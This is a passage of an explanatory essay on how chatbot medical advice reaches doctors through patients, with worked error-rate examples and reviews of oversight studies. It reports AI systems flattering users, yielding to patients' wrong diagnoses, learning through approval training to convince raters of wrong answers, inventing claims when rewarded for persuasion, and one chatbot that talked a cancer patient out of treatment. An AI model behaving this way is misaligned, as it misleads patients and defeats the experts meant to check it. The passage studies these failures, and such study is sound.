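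This works well for a clinic that uses Claude to draft advice, because a doctor can read the full draft before the patient does. When a woman asks a chatbot about her headache, she gets the answer first, and a professional reviews it later, if at all. By then she may have shortened it to one word. Anthropic also requires that people who receive high-risk advice know that AI helped to produce it. The patients in the Polish and Turkish studies already knew this, but their doctors often did not.

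OpenAI similarly bans using its services for tailored medical or legal advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", as quoted by Tom's Guide. The quoted wording does not define appropriate involvement. A doctor who reads the whole conversation and one who hears a patient's summary are both involved, but they have very different chances of catching a mistake.

### The expert's verdict seldom reaches the developer

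Suppose the doctor asks the woman how quickly her headache came on, sends her for a scan and finds a bleed. She and her doctor now know that the chatbot's main suggestion, migraine, was wrong. The developer's record is a conversation that ended with that suggestion, and perhaps a thumbs-up she gave before she left home. To correct the record, she would have to return to the conversation after her treatment and report the scan result.

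In a sandwiching experiment, the experts' grades go back to the researchers, who use them to improve the method. Doctors do similar grading when they correct chatbot answers in ordinary practice, but their corrections go to the patient. Bowkis and colleagues note that in most fields, later research and real-world results reveal many of the mistakes that reviewers missed. They worry about AI alignment because a serious mistake there could do catastrophic harm before anyone corrected it. Medical advice carries less of this risk because doctors correct many individual mistakes in time, but a developer can learn from those corrections only if it hears about them.

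Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens. The nearest figure comes from the Google study, which relied on Fitbit users to report what their clinicians had concluded, and fewer than one in ten did. Many of the others presumably never saw a clinician, so this figure doesn't show what share of verdicts went unreported. But ordinary chatbot users have less reason to report back than study participants do.

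The verdicts that patients do report back to the chatbot are unlikely to be typical. A patient who wants to dispute her doctor's opinion has a reason to return to the chatbot, while one who accepts it may stop asking, like the woman in the Turkish study whose doctor reassured her. A developer that judges its medical advice by ratings and complaints could therefore miss a large share of the mistakes that doctors find, as well as those that no doctor sees.

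Some verdicts probably reach developers unintentionally. More than half of the recent users in the Gallup survey had turned to AI after seeing a doctor, and many will have told the model what the doctor said. A developer could look for such conversations, subject to its privacy rules, and compare the doctor's reported opinion with the model's earlier answers. But the patient's account of that opinion may be as incomplete as the account the patient gave the doctor of the chatbot's answer.

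## How do error rates change when a lay person stands before the checker?

An expert who catches 90% of the mistakes she sees can still miss most of a chatbot's mistakes, because users decide which answers to show her. Users can also change an answer when they relay it, or unknowingly give her the same piece of evidence twice. If they bring only a summary, she can't question the model. No study has measured all of these effects together. The calculations in this section are original illustrations, and their inputs are invented unless they come from a named study.

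### Which answers reach the expert

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Users take 30% of the right answers to an expert but only 15% of the wrong ones, so she sees 270 right answers and 15 wrong ones. She catches 90% of the errors she sees, or 13.5 on average. The other 86.5 errors go uncaught, 85 of them because users never took them to her.

Now suppose users are good at spotting trouble and bring 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. The same expert catches 54 errors and has fewer answers to review:

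| Which answers users bring | Answers reviewed | Error rate among them | Errors caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 10% | 90 |
| 28.5%, chosen at random | 285 | 10% | 26 |
| 30% of right answers, 15% of wrong | 285 | 5.3% | 13.5 |
| 20% of right answers, 60% of wrong | 240 | 25% | 54 |

A lay intermediary does better than a random sample if she brings wrong answers to the expert more often than right ones, and worse if she brings them less often. The share of all errors caught is the share of wrong answers that users bring, multiplied by the share of those that the expert catches. If users bring 15 of every 100 wrong answers to an expert who catches 90% of the errors he sees, he catches 13.5. A perfect expert would catch 15, but if users brought 30 wrong answers instead, the original expert would catch 27.

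Users may well bring wrong answers to experts less often, because some wrong answers lead them to stay at home. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 29% of US chatbot users said they use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor or other provider. KFF found that 7% of all adults had asked AI for help deciding whether to seek professional mental health care. For these people, the AI's answer affects whether anyone checks it.

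Suppose half of the 100 wrong answers are too alarming and half are too reassuring. Users take 25% of the alarming answers and 5% of the reassuring ones to the expert, so the overall rate is still 15%. The expert catches about 11 of the 50 alarming errors but only about 2 of the 50 reassuring ones, which are probably more dangerous.

Could users do better by bringing the answers they doubt? Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how well people can judge answers that they can't check. They showed high school graduates eight hard maths, physics and chemistry problems with an AI model's answers, half of them wrong, and paid a bonus for each correct judgment. Each person saw the answers in one of five forms. The last two columns of the table put the results into the model above, on the assumption that users take every answer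 they doubt to the expert:

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Answers reviewed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 402 | 41 |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 276 | 38 |
| The answer and a summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 355 | 44 |
| The answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 271 | 41 |
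| The answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 344 | 48 |

People who saw only the answer could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their doubts would lead the expert to 41 errors, while she would catch 36 in a random sample of the same size. Showing people arguments on both sides looks best for catching errors, but each condition had only 25 people, so most of the differences between conditions could be due to chance.

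Patients also sometimes bring answers they believe, as did the woman who announced that she had a migraine. If people who saw only the answer brought every answer they believed, the expert would review 598 answers and catch 49 errors, slightly fewer than in a random sample of that size.

### When the claim changes on the way

So far, the expert has judged exactly what the model said. Suppose now that the user turns 20% of right answers into wrong claims before they reach her, for example by shortening "probably migraine, but go to hospital if it peaked within minutes" to "it's a migraine". Suppose the user also turns 10% of wrong answers into right claims, perhaps by dropping the mistaken part. The expert still rejects 90% of wrong claims, and she also rejects 5% of right ones.

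Of the model's right answers, 80% arrive intact, and she rejects 5% of those. The other 20% arrive as wrong claims, and she rejects 90% of those. In total she rejects 22% of the model's right answers. The same sum for wrong answers gives:

| Expert's verdict, compared with the model's answer | No changes on the way | With changes |
|---|---|---|
| Approves after a wrong answer (false acceptance) | 10% | 18.5% |
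| Rejects after a right answer (false rejection) | 5% | 22% |

The expert judges claims as well as before, and she is right to reject a wrong one no matter who introduced the mistake. But her verdict is misleading when someone treats it as a judgment of the model. A developer that used such verdicts to evaluate its model would record correct answers as wrong four times as often as it should. A patient might stop trusting a chatbot even though the patient was the one who left out its warning.

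The changes also make the chatbot seem less accurate to the expert. With the 285 answers from the first example, she would hear 67.5 wrong claims on average (24%), including 54 that users introduced. She could honestly report that chatbots are wrong about a quarter of the time, although this one is wrong in 10% of its answers and in only 5.3% of those that users brought to her. She would also approve about seven wrong claims, compared with one or two without the changes.

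In medicine, the chance that a lay person spoils a right answer may be higher than 20%. In the Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, users named a relevant condition at most half as often as the models mentioned one. For a programmer who pastes in a complete bug report, the chance is close to zero.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A chatbot's diagnosis and a matching description of symptoms give a doctor two separate reasons to believe the diagnosis only if neither prompted the other.

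The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a diagnosis. It is the chance of seeing that evidence in someone who has the condition, divided by the chance of seeing it in someone who doesn't. To update a probability, we turn it into odds, multiply by the ratio and turn the result back. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of some condition before the doctor hears anything, or odds of 1 to 9. The chatbot's suggestion has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the patient's account of her symptoms has a ratio of 4:

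| What the doctor takes into account | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The chatbot's suggestion alone | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| The patient's account alone | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Both, as independent evidence | 12 to 9 | 57% |
| Both, but the chatbot prompted the account, which adds nothing | 3 to 9 | 25% |

A doctor who starts treatment when a diagnosis is more likely than not would treat this patient if she assumed the patient's account was independent of the chatbot, but would hold off if she knew the chatbot had told the patient what to report. Most real cases probably fall in between. If the account still added some information, with a likelihood ratio of 2, the probability of the diagnosis would be 40%.

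The patient can also influence the chatbot. If the chatbot's suggestion only restates what her account already implies, it adds nothing and the probability is 31%. The chatbot may also be repeating her own guess. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested nine models on 1,391 written cases. Another model played the patient, who described the case and then pushed a particular diagnosis for three turns without adding medical facts. The tested models switched to the patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 43.0% when the patient claimed a rare disease and a long history of dismissal by doctors.

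This weakens the chatbot's suggestion as evidence. Suppose a chatbot names the condition for 60% of patients who have it and 20% of those who don't, which gives the ratio of 3. If it would also give in to 23.2% of the remaining patients in each group when they pressed for that diagnosis, it would name the condition for 69% of pressing patients who have it and 39% of those who don't. The ratio falls to 1.8, and the suggestion raises the probability from 10% to only 17%. At the 43.0% rate, the probability would rise to only 14%.

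These patients were simulated and described their cases in more clinical detail than most people could. When the patient's diagnosis was wrong but close to the right one, the nine models adopted it in 32.1% of conversations on average. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, two recent models that ordinary users can get for free, did so in 10.7% and 15.7%. But a simple objection could also make a model abandon a right answer. When the patient disagreed without naming any diagnosis, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average.

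Asking again makes the problem worse. A patient who hears the same suggestion three times and counts each as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 will move from 10% to 75%. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that when a chatbot chooses examples to fit a user's current belief, she becomes more confident in that belief even if she reasons perfectly from what she sees. Her only mistake is assuming that the examples are a fair sample. On average, such users' beliefs get no closer to the truth.

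In one experiment, 557 people had three rounds to guess the rule behind sets of three numbers. Only 5.9% of those who used an ordinary chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw examples chosen at random, regardless of their guesses. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. A five-minute number puzzle is very different from a worrying symptom, but the result suggests that a doctor should give little weight to how sure a patient sounds after a long conversation with a chatbot.

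In principle, people can correct for a chatbot's flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) models users who know how far a chatbot tends to lean their way and discount its advice by that amount. Users who underestimate this tendency discount too little. A doctor is in a harder position than either group because she may not know who first suggested the diagnosis.

### Several small checks or one large one

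An expert who can question the model may find an error that she would miss in its finished answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyze when a person with limited time and attention can rely on such questions. They build on the theory of interactive proofs from computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be dishonest. Zhang and colleagues drop the classical assumption that the verifier never makes mistakes.

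In the running example, an AI model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer picks one requirement at random, for example that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. She asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

Two numbers describe each check:

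- **The false-pass bound, q,** is the highest chance that a wrong claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. If the schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, a random check misses the problem 99% of the time, so q is 0.99.
- **The execution bound, c,** is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly.

A check is sure to expose a wrong claim only if it hits the error and the person does it properly, so the chance that a wrong claim passes is at most

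1 − c × (1 − q)

A wrong claim has to pass every check, so its chances of passing each one multiply, and the product soon becomes small. But a right claim also needs the model to give a usable reply at every check, with probability at least a, and the person to avoid a slip, with probability at least c. After n checks with the same bounds, she accepts a right claim with probability at least (a × c)ⁿ. More checks therefore reduce false acceptance but increase false rejection. In the classical theory, as *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes it, more rounds of questions reduce both.

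The clearest example in the work by Zhang and colleagues concerns a large multiplication. A model claims that one 20-by-20 grid of numbers is the product of two others. A person could multiply the two grids in full, which would expose any error if she made no slips. She could instead run a quick test with a random string of zeros and ones, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. The researchers assume that she gets the full multiplication right 93.8% of the time and each quick test about 99% of the time. She wants to accept no more than 5% of wrong products and reject no more than 10% of right ones:

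| Review | Wrong products accepted, at most | Right products accepted, at least | Meets both targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| One quick test | 50.4% | 98.2% | No |
| Three quick tests | 12.8% | 94.7% | No |
| Four quick tests | 6.5% | 92.9% | No |
| Five quick tests | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

The rows for one and three tests use the same formulas. The full multiplication fails because the person has only one chance to do a demanding calculation correctly. The quick tests are much weaker, but each is easy to do, and a wrong product would have to pass all five. With six or more tests, the guarantee for right products falls below 90%.

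The advantage depends on the assumed figures. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would meet both targets by itself. Small checks also need a reasonable chance of covering the error. For the schedule with 100 requirements, an organizer who does 90% of her checks correctly would need more than 300 passed random checks to reach the 5% target. No people took part in the research, so it works out the consequences of a given reliability without measuring how reliable people are.

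Zhang and colleagues tested questioning between AI models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Sonnet 4.6. Haiku accepted 15% of the wrong first answers and 67% of the right ones without any change. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones and 25% of the right ones. Haiku may not have known enough to ask useful questions on the harder test. If so, a few questions from a neurologist would test a chatbot's claims better than a long conversation with a patient.

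### What a summary takes away

A doctor who hears only "it's a migraine" can't see what premises or assumptions the model used, so can't question them. In the multiplication example, running one quick test instead of five raises the highest chance of accepting a wrong product from 3.3% to 50.4%, but nobody knows the equivalent figures for a diagnosis.

A doctor who hears only the model's diagnosis can still test it by questioning and examining the patient, but she has to start from scratch, doing work that the model's reasoning might have saved her. A mathematician who hears only that a chatbot has proved a theorem is worse off, because she would have to find the proof herself.

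Much of this loss may come from the missing material rather than the lack of conversation. Zhang and colleagues point out that the quick test works on a written product without any dialogue. They leave open whether questioning a model is better than reading a fixed document with the same evidence.

Some methods do need direct access to the model. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the verifier can save the model's state, ask a question, return to the saved point and continue from there. For some kinds of computation, this lets the verifier check a model's output without assuming that any model is truthful, and more efficiently than earlier methods that avoid that assumption. A doctor who knows only that a patient's chatbot said "migraine" can't return it to the moment before that answer and ask something else.

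Relayed claims also change between reviews, because some patients take the doctor's objection back to the chatbot and return with a new version. The guarantee in the work by Zhang and colleagues covers one review of one fixed claim, and each new version starts a new review. If each review independently had a 5% chance of accepting a wrong claim, the chance of accepting at least one of ten wrong versions would be about 40%.

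### Training on the user's approval

The first calculation treated the share of wrong answers that users bring to experts as fixed, but training could change it. A model rewarded for pleasing users will learn to give answers that satisfy them, and satisfied users have less reason to consult an expert.

Suppose training makes wrong answers more convincing, so that the users who brought the expert 60% of them now bring only 30%. She then catches 27 of the model's 100 errors instead of 54, although neither her skill nor the model's accuracy has changed. The same training would have to remove 37 of the 100 errors to keep the number of uncaught errors from rising.

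Patients can also reject an expert's correction because the model has convinced them. Manoranjan and colleagues recount the case of Joe Riley, a man with chronic leukaemia whose chatbot convinced him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make him worse. He refused the treatment even after the chatbot was contradicted by two doctors who had written a study it cited and misdescribed. By the time he relented it was too late, and he died of his cancer. If a fifth of patients sided with the chatbot after the expert had caught its mistake, 43 of the 54 errors caught would be corrected.

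The most direct evidence that training a model on human approval makes its errors harder to notice comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models with human feedback and gave people a few minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. The models became better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

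*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar trade-off. Training with human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%, while several kinds of misleading language became more common. Rewarding persuasion directly has stronger effects. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model earned rewards only for changing a listener's beliefs. In one test with stubborn listeners, its made-up claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six. Developers of medical chatbots don't train for persuasion alone, so this result indicates the direction of the effect but not its likely size.

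Approval ratings may also discourage the questions that recover missing facts. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a project to improve chatbots already in use, found that users often saved their thumbs-up for the final answer instead of giving it to an early clarifying question. A system that learned to predict thumbs-up ratings therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions. A chatbot trained on such ratings would be less likely to ask how quickly a headache came on. The project did not train directly on these ratings and used them only as one score among several for ranking answers.

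Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when training makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. Under light training, this happens if answers that agree earn a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. For a given difference in reward, the shift is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the share of answers that agreed before training. A model that agreed half the time would shift about five times as much as one that agreed 5% of the time. Training on approval should therefore increase this agreement most where the model was already unsure. In their experiments, such differences in reward were common, and the models drifted in every setting tested.

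It is less clear that people's ratings usually favour agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three collections of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The two answers were equally agreeable in most comparisons in two of the collections, and in the largest share of comparisons in the third. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. This weakens the simple account that raters teach models to flatter. But raters in one collection strongly favoured agreement with users' invalid claims about moral and personal matters, by 23.4 points, while those in another slightly favoured disagreement.

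The same study found a larger effect after training. Inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models when a matching profile of the user appeared directly before the question. A chatbot that knows a patient's long-standing worries may therefore be more likely to confirm them, which would make its suggestion weaker evidence for the doctor.

A model could learn to agree without any reward for agreement. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, analyse a company whose model is less reliable on the user's topic than advertised. The company wants the user to believe the advertising. If she checks all answers equally often, the company does best by exaggerating the model's answers, because a more reliable model's answers would differ more from what she expected. If she checks surprising answers often enough compared with unsurprising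 ones, the company does best by moving some answers towards what she already believes, because she is less likely to check those.

Patients who take only surprising answers to a doctor could create the same incentive. Experts would also seldom see the errors this produces, because a patient has no reason to ask anyone about an answer that confirms what she already thought. The result is a theorem about an idealized company, and there is no evidence that developers design their models this way.

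Together, these studies make it likely that approval training can hide errors from users, though the size of the effect in current products is uncertain. Wen and colleagues measured whether people noticed a wrong answer, but nobody seems to have compared which answers people take to an expert before and after a model learns from their approval.

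## Can the route to the expert be repaired or bypassed?

Some repairs leave the patient in the middle and help her carry more of what the expert needs. Others send the material straight to a clinician. They recover different losses, and most of them give the expert something more to read:

| Repair | What it could recover | Extra work for the expert |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that prepares the patient for a visit | Facts and questions she would not have thought of | Little |
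| Asking patients whether they used AI | The source of the claim | One question, plus whatever it leads to |
| Passing on the whole conversation | The patient's wording, the alternatives and the warnings | Reading all of it |
| A short structured handover | Most of the same, if the summary is accurate | Seconds |
| Discussion with other patients | A second look at a worrying answer | None |
| An AI-taken history that a clinician must approve | Answers that patients would never have brought | A review of every case |
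| AI advice given directly to the clinician | Everything lost in the relay | Reading and judging the advice |

### Preparing the patient

Tan and colleagues at Google ran the largest trial of preparing patients for appointments. Their chatbot asks about the visit and the symptoms, explains what is likely to happen, answers general questions, helps the patient list things to ask and writes a summary. A control group used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with only basic instructions to stay on health topics, avoid medical advice and keep a summary.

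The trial ran in Google's health app from November 2025 to May 2026. The researchers randomized 5,960 people, but most never started, and the analysis covers 866 conversations with 802 people. Three primary care doctors, who did not know how the study was designed, rated 272 completed conversations. Patients filled in a survey after 460 conversations.

| Outcome | Preparation chatbot | Basic chatbot |
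|---|---|---|
| Doctor rated every step comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Doctor rated the questions and summary well matched to the patient | 98.9% | 90.4% |
| Doctor rated every step medically safe | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| Patient felt prepared | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Patient felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |

The difference in safety could be due to chance, while the other four were statistically significant. But nobody observed the appointments. Two weeks later, only 59 people reported having seen a clinician. Of these, 71.7% of the preparation group and 69.2% of the control group said they had raised the topics on their list. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the trial. Everyone in it used a chatbot, so it can't show whether preparing with AI is better than jotting down questions on paper.

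The preparation chatbot was weakest at gathering facts. Doctors rated that step comprehensive in 74.6% of conversations, because the chatbot asked only enough to tailor its advice. Those facts may be the most useful thing a patient can bring to an expert who has to check a claim. One clear advantage of the approach is that patients arrive with questions instead of a diagnosis. In the antidepressant trial, too, a general question worked better than a request for a named brand.

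### Asking about AI and passing on the conversation

The easiest repair is for doctors to ask every patient, as routinely as they ask about medicines, whether they have looked anything up or talked to a chatbot. Some people in the Polish survey had kept quiet because the physician didn't ask, but far more had done so because they feared a bad reaction, so the question has to sound routine. Nobody appears to have tested whether asking makes patients more open.

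A patient who says yes may remember only part of the answer, but the whole conversation is usually on her phone. The best evidence on giving doctors the conversation comes from *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). At a primary care clinic in Boston, Google's experimental medical chatbot AMIE interviewed 100 patients up to five days before an urgent appointment and suggested possible diagnoses. The researchers then sent each patient's doctor the transcript and a summary.

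The doctors returned 60 surveys. In 16 of them, the doctor had not had a chance to look at either document. In the other 44, doctors found the material helpful in 75% and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%. Some transcripts went unread because research staff had to send them by email. Some doctors also disliked receiving them outside their usual preparation time, because they ended up reviewing the same patient more than once.

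AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 55 of 98 cases, while its full list of up to seven suggestions included that diagnosis in 88. If every patient had told their doctor only the first suggestion, doctors would have heard a wrong diagnosis in 43 cases, including 33 where the right one was further down the list.

Doctors told the researchers that AMIE's patients arrived with a coherent story, while patients who search online on their own bring conflicting information that doesn't fit their case. But the study had no comparison group, and the researchers interviewed the ten doctors who had seen the most participants. AMIE also led the conversation, which ordinary chatbots mostly don't. A transcript from an ordinary chatbot will often lack important facts, but the doctor can see that they are missing. If the woman with the headache had shown her doctor the exchange, the doctor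 would have noticed that the chatbot never asked how fast the pain came on.

A summary is quicker to read. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, asked ten outpatient doctors how they would want to review an AI's work. The doctors preferred the layout they already used for their own notes, which separates what the patient reports from findings, assessment and plan. They also wanted the original conversation beside it. For a chatbot's claim, a handover could be as short as this one for the headache case:

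| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Facts the patient gave | Terrible headache since lunch, light hurts, feels sick |
| Answer | Migraine most likely |
| Alternatives | Emergency care if the pain peaked within minutes |
| Doubts | Nobody asked how quickly it peaked |

A doctor could read this in ten seconds, and the last line gives her the question to ask. Clinicians seem to value having uncertainty recorded. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when they edited AI-drafted notes, they added hedging more often than they removed it. They may also find the facts more useful than the suggested diagnosis. In the Chinese trial, 72 doctors found the chatbot's reports useful, and 56 of them named history collection among the most valuable features (*Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*).

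A summary can be wrong. Vedadi and colleagues found invented details in 12.5% of the AI's notes, although clinicians who wrote notes on the same cases misremembered things at least as often. In one case, the AI left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Comparing a summary with its source is slow. In a small test that *CARE* (2026) describes, three clinicians took about 11 minutes per document, whether or not a tool flagged missing content for them. A doctor with a 15-minute appointment can't do that, so she would have to rely on the handover and open the transcript only when something looked odd. No one has tested whether this helps doctors catch a chatbot's mistakes.

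### Asking other patients

Before seeing a doctor, a patient can show an AI's answer to people with the same illness. This takes none of the doctor's time and could help users, who rarely know which answers to doubt. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (He, 2026) studies House086, a Chinese forum for lymphoma patients and their families with more than 166,000 members. It analyzes 337 discussions in which someone brought up AI.

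Forum members mostly helped the person and ignored the AI. In one thread, a frightened patient asked for urgent help after a chatbot gave an alarming reading of some test results. Others quickly looked at the same results, reassured the patient and gave practical advice, but only one suggested that the AI might have misread the report. Members mostly ignored the AI even when people had come to the forum to compare its answer with other sources. Those who did comment on the AI were more often cautious than approving.

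About one in six of those who brought up AI felt overwhelmed by what it had told them, so calming them down was useful in itself. The replies may also have corrected some mistakes, because members who read the test results themselves can contradict the chatbot without discussing it. But He did not assess whether the forum's advice was right. An AI model extracted the data from the threads and one researcher checked it, but no second person coded the threads independently. Reassurance is also risky if the alarming answer was correct. Peers can catch some errors, but this study doesn't show that they do so reliably.

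### An AI history that a doctor must approve

A clinic can also send the AI's output directly to the doctor, so the patient doesn't have to relay it. Vedadi and colleagues tested a version of AMIE that interviews the patient but may not give a diagnosis or advice. It writes a note and a draft message, and the patient receives the message only after a doctor has approved or edited it.

This would address several losses. Every case reaches a doctor, including those where a reassuring answer would have kept the patient at home. In the earlier invented example, the expert would catch 90 of the 100 errors instead of 13.5, but would have to review more than three times as many answers. The patient also describes her symptoms before she hears any diagnosis, so her account is better independent evidence, although the AI's questions can still influence what she says.

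Actors played patients in 60 cases. They talked to the AI, to primary care doctors early in their careers, and to nurse practitioners or physician assistants. All three groups had to withhold advice, and more experienced doctors then reviewed the notes. The AI covered 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners thought worth asking about, compared with 40.0% for the doctors and 51.7% for the other clinicians. Its leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the doctors and 63.3% for the other clinicians. The clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, so the comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage.

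Reviewing the AI's work took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The benefit of the review is less clear. The doctors' edits did not improve the AI's diagnoses in 93.3% of cases, including 21.7% in which the edits made the diagnoses worse. However, the reviewers consistently corrected details the AI had invented, and they often added tests or more urgent care. Reviewers and independent raters may also have disagreed about what a note is for, since some reviewers edited with billing in mind. Reviewers found the work demanding, partly because the AI's notes were long. They could request a follow-up consultation but wanted easier ways to contact the patient.

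The Boston study, published in *The Lancet* in October 2026, tested AMIE with real patients instead of actors (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses before they saw their doctor, but another doctor watched every conversation live. These supervisors never had to stop any of the 100 conversations on safety grounds, though the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%.

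The supervisors did step in for smaller reasons, and Brodeur and colleagues describe three occasions. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency. In another, the supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that in the published version, supervisors corrected or added to as many as six conversations.

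Live supervision uses more of doctors' time than it saves. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 coaching conversations, warns that clinicians can't sustain attention if they have to review every message, and that fatigue leads to errors. Occasional spot checks miss important failures. Consumer chatbots would require far more review. If each of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health in a week needed one minute of a doctor's time, the reviews would occupy 125,000 doctors working 40 hours a week.

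One way to reduce the load on experts is to send them only the difficult cases. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India that passes questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. This works when the chatbot detects that it can't answer, but a confident wrong answer reaches the health worker without expert review.

Approval also creates a record of the doctor's corrections, which the developer can learn from. A randomized study of AMIE across the United States with Included Health, a virtual care provider, may provide better evidence on the whole approach. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* described the study as ongoing in August 2026, and no results seem to be available yet.

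### AI advice for the clinician

If the clinician gets the AI's advice directly, the patient doesn't have to relay it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested this at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2025. The study randomized 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without an AI model. The model commented on their notes as they wrote them and showed a red alert when it detected a serious problem.

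The primary outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. The unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with AI, and the adjustment probably reversed this because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients to the control group and 90 to the AI group.

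The AI did improve the clinical officers' notes. Reviewers of 2,000 visits found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, so any drop in treatment failures from better decisions is hard to detect.

The red alerts show that good advice can go unused even when it reaches the clinician intact. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of them and rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the officers' response to the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Since most of the advice was good, many of these responses were probably false rejections. But the officers had a median of 11 minutes with each patient and may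 have known things that weren't in the record.

### How clinicians and models mislead each other

A doctor who consults a model directly can distort its answer as easily as a patient can. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult published cases. Each model first worked on a case alone, then received it again with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis.

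The models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when the clinician's reasoning was expert and 5.4 points less often when it was misleading. Part of the gain came from the models repeating the expert's list, which contained the right answer. Models also varied widely. Misleading input lowered GPT-4o's rate by 29.8 points and had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Pro's.

The misleading reasoning also included harmful next steps, some of which could have killed the patient. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of these potentially fatal steps. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut this to 5.3%. Telling three newer models that the clinician was unsure recovered accuracy lost to misleading input.

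A doctor can easily mistake a model's repetition of her own opinion for a second opinion. She can largely avoid this by asking for the model's answer before giving her own.

Doctors who edit AI drafts make a different kind of mistake, which is to leave in statements they should have changed. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee et al., 2025), nine eye surgeons in India were asked to answer 144 patient questions about cataract surgery. When the surgeons could edit a draft directly, they changed only 23.6% of the answers. One surgeon would have told patients to wash their hair after two weeks, but he left in advice to do so after one because it was "not completely wrong". Others caught errors, such as a statement that surgeons put no needle in the eye.

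The drafts still helped. Other surgeons judged 14 of the answers written from scratch harmful, compared with 7 of those that began as an editable draft. The answering surgeons averaged 28 seconds with a draft and 52 without one. When they edited a draft, they took about 50 seconds, so nearly all the time saved came from drafts they approved unchanged. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), by contrast, three physicians changed only about 8% of the content of AI-drafted reports but reported no significant time savings because they still had to verify everything.

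### Why patients may want their own route

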